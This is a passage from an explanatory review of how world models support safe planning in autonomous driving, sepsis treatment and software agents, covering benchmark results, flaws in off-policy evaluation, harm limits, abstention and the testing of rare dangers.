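They then tested whether the model could choose between two driving policies. The test used 300 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving records, in which one policy succeeded and the other failed. The model generated a video for each proposed path, a separate reward model scored the videos, and the system took the path with the higher score. NAVSIM rates the result for safety, progress and comfort, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

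| Way of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Either policy alone | 47–48 |
| Vista's predictions | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two policies | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulator clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim with simulator clips | 74.1 |
| Always choosing the better path | 94.2 |

The simulator clips added 4.4 points, so most of ReSim's lead over Vista came from other differences. Choosing with Vista was worse than averaging the policies, which requires no world model.

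On a similar set of 200 NAVSIM scenes, the score was 78.3 with the accident-trained model and 63.7 with Vista. A perfect choice would have scored 95.9. Neither model had trained on NAVSIM, so this result is better evidence than the results on accident clips that training on crashes helps in unfamiliar scenes.

A world model that fails to predict crashes does more damage when a policy trains inside it. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) started with a driving policy that scored 88.1 on the whole NAVSIM test. Training it further in a world model that had learned only from safe driving lowered its score to 85.3. Such a model can omit an obstacle from the predicted scene, so the policy gets a good reward for a dangerous path.

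Yan and colleagues then made artificial crashes by editing recorded scenes. They picked a target such as a wall, a pedestrian or the edge of the road, bent the car's path smoothly towards it, and calculated what the scene would look like from the new path. With these crashes in the training data, the policy's score rose to 89.1, and further changes to the model and the reward brought it to 89.8. Crashes made up a fifth of the world model's training examples. When they made up half, the final score was 87.4. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower score to the simplified physics of the artificial scenes.

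### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and they still debate the right balance. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, split into four-hour blocks, and that in each block it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), it picks the treatment with the highest estimated value in that state, and its main evaluation used weighted importance sampling.

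Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, trained similar policies to examine this general approach in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). The learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. Almost none had gone untreated, so the data contained almost no evidence against withholding treatment.

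The usual checks did not reliably expose this error. One check used a learned model to estimate the policy's value, counting survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted by 0.95 for each four-hour block. Over an average stay of 13 blocks, a policy that saved everyone would be worth about 51. The model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, although 21% of the patients in the records had died. To reach 70, the policy would have to save everyone and make the average stay about half as long.

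Weighted importance sampling gave more believable values, but it gave the highest value to a policy of never treating anyone. Only patients who had received no fluids or vasopressors counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. For the learned policy, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Their stays were unusually short, so the estimate contained almost no evidence about long, difficult cases.

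A third check compared death rates with the gap between the recommended and actual doses. Deaths were lowest where the doses matched, but this is weak evidence for the learned policy, because recommending random doses or no treatment produced similar curves. The curves were similar because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

None of this proves that the AI Clinician's own advice was harmful. Its developers replied to other critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), writing that nothing indicated their policy favoured the least sick patients. They also accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimator might be biased.

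Seven years later, most of the evidence still comes from old records. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 publications and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. They describe most current studies as retrospective, preclinical or limited to one task, and call for prospective trials at several hospitals, with patients followed from the start of a system's use. In *Beyond Generative AI*, Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025) found that few systems compare treatments and that treatment-planning systems are rare. They also warn that a simulated future can look realistic but be wrong about a treatment's effects.

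New sepsis policies have the same limitation. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on one database and checked it on another, but both contain past cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) again scores its policy with weighted importance sampling, and reports that the recommendations matched doctors' choices less often in complex cases. Fewer matches provide less evidence about how the policy would perform, so the estimates are probably weakest for those cases.

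### Software agents that describe an action before taking it

A language model can serve as a software agent's world model by predicting in words what an action will do. Gu and colleagues applied this to websites in 2024 with WebDreamer. A language model describes what would probably happen after each candidate click and scores the description, and the agent takes the click with the best score. More recently, *MLE-World* (2026) predicts a machine learning program's printed output before anyone runs it, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of software environment with one model.

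A world model can predict an action's visible output correctly and still let the agent cause harm. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change a computer's state without producing informative output. A world model that predicted a blank response would be accurate, but the agent would have no warning that it was about to destroy the only copy of the file.

Harm can also appear later, as in the example in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) of an agent that changes a database's structure and causes damage that shows up one or two steps afterwards. Suppose the change removes a column that a billing program reads every night. The change itself succeeds, so a model that predicts only the next response rates it as safe.

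There is little evidence yet that agents can foresee this kind of harm. *Outcome-Aware Agents* tests its models in small artificial worlds where the true consequences are known, not in real software. The paper also withdraws the positive result reported in its first version. In every run, the causal model had learned no causal links, and the agent test had only checked whether a model knew that setting a variable to a value gives it that value.

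Access to a simulation may not be enough either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studied agents that could try out actions in a copy of the environment or in generated rollouts. It recommends that agents treat each simulation as an uncertain hypothesis and check several possible outcomes, rather than run one simulation to confirm a plan they already prefer.

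### Separate predictions and limits on harm

If a model predicts only the total return, a rare penalty can have little effect on the average. A penalty that someone adds later can also make a previously harmless error matter, as in the two-state example. Engineers can instead train a separate predictor of harm, give it extra examples of crashes, and test it on its own.

Yan and colleagues used separate penalties for predicted collisions, leaving the road and hitting low structures. With the full reward, training cut the policy's collision rate from 1.8% to 1.6%. Without these penalties, the rate stayed at 1.8%. This suggests that the penalties help, but the improvement is only two collisions per thousand scenes.

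A planner can still trade safety for speed if the reward for speed outweighs the penalty. The reward used with the accident-trained model makes this harder by multiplying the score for progress, comfort and safe distance by a safety factor between 0 and 1, which falls when the generated video contains a collision.

Another option is to set a limit on harm:

choose the plan with the highest expected return among those with P(harm) ≤ δ

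This avoids having to assign a value to a death, but someone still has to choose the limit δ. Small risks also add up. A car that accepts a 0.1% risk of collision at each of 200 cut-ins has an 18% chance of at least one collision, so the limit may need to cover a whole journey or a whole fleet.

A limit on the predicted probability of a collision gives no protection if that probability is wrong, because every plan satisfies the limit when the model never predicts a collision. A longer search is more likely to find a dangerous plan that the model wrongly rates as safe, just as it is more likely to find a plan whose return the model overrates.

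### Planning for bad outcomes, and declining to plan

A planner can also judge each plan by its worst outcomes. Under the strictest version, the planner considers only the worst possible result, so it would never cut in, however small the risk. It might not be able to drive at all, because even a parked car can be hit. A milder version, *conditional value at risk*, averages over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. If that share is 1%, a planner that gains 1 from a cut-in and loses 1,000 in a collision will cut in only when the risk is below 1 in 100,000, a limit 100 times stricter than under the ordinary average.

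These methods also need a model that generates bad outcomes. If collisions never appear in the rollouts, the worst 1% look as safe as the rest. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes another safeguard, the *shield*, which overrides unsafe actions as the car drives. A shield might brake whenever the gap ahead is too short. Such a rule works even when the world model is wrong, but it covers only the hazards its designers thought of.

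*Abstention* means that the system leaves the decision to a person or a safe default. High uncertainty can trigger it, but an ensemble's uncertainty estimate fails when all its models make the same mistake. A lack of relevant records is sometimes a better trigger. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have used often enough to evaluate. This would have excluded withholding treatment from the sickest patients, however highly the algorithm valued that option.

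Abstaining also requires a usable fallback. A doctor at the bedside can take over, but a driver who gets control half a second before a collision can't do much. Software agents often have more time, so asking before deleting files may cause only a short delay.

### Testing rare dangers

Ordinary test data contain too few dangerous events to reveal these failures, so some researchers build tests around such events. Yan and colleagues made 450 clips in which the car follows an unsafe path, and measured how well the predicted obstacles near that path overlapped with the true ones. The overlap was 21% for the better of two models trained only on safe driving and 46% for their own model. *CounterScene* (2026) edits recorded scenes so that a vehicle that gave way no longer does. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) includes 300 scenarios in which an instruction conflicts with what is on the road. The driving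 model performed significantly worse in these scenarios, apparently because it followed the instruction regardless of its surroundings. The search for hazards in the Veo study had a similar purpose.

A model that always predicts a crash would score perfectly on a test made up only of accidents, so these tests need to be paired with uneventful scenes, as in the survivorship study. Accident-only tests also can't establish how often accidents will happen on the road.

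The survivorship researchers took a first step towards a real trial by having a person drive a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. Afterwards, the system used each world model to choose between continuing and braking at 60 recorded moments from six runs. Once the dummy had begun to enter the van's path, the system chose to brake every time with the accident-trained model but only 30% of the time with Vista. Before the dummy moved, when continuing was correct, the system chose to continue every time with Vista and 90% of the time with the accident-trained model, whose three errors all came just before the crossing. These results are encouraging, but neither model ever controlled the van.

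For medicine, Qazi and colleagues recommend small prospective pilots before wider use, with clear rules for when the system should abstain. A small pilot can catch common failures, but it can't rule out rare ones. If none of 300 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Benefits can be just as hard to confirm, since a trial would need about 6,300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 21% to 19%. Hospitals would therefore have to keep counting outcomes as they expanded the system's use, and be ready to stop using it.

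### What caution costs

Waiting for better evidence can also lead to deaths. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality of over 40% from septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. A new treatment policy therefore has to be compared with current practice rather than perfect care. Gottesman and colleagues, despite their criticisms, argue that it is unethical not to use data that could improve patients' health.

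Some evidence suggests that imperfect systems can help, although it comes from a system that detects sepsis, not one that chooses treatments. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert system called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so confounding could explain part of the difference. Hospitals also can't assume that any system is better than none. The same review describes a widely used rival, the Epic Sepsis Model, that detected only 33% of cases and was right in only 12% of its alerts.

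Too much caution can make a system less safe. When Yan and colleagues removed the rewards for progress, their policy's score fell from 89.8 to 76.8 and its collision rate rose from 1.6% to 2.0%. They suggest that a car with no goal may behave unpredictably or stay too long in dangerous places.

The right amount of caution also depends on the penalty assigned to a collision. In the cut-in example, if that penalty were above about 1,300 instead of 1,000, the car would do better never to cut in than to rely on the accident-trained model.
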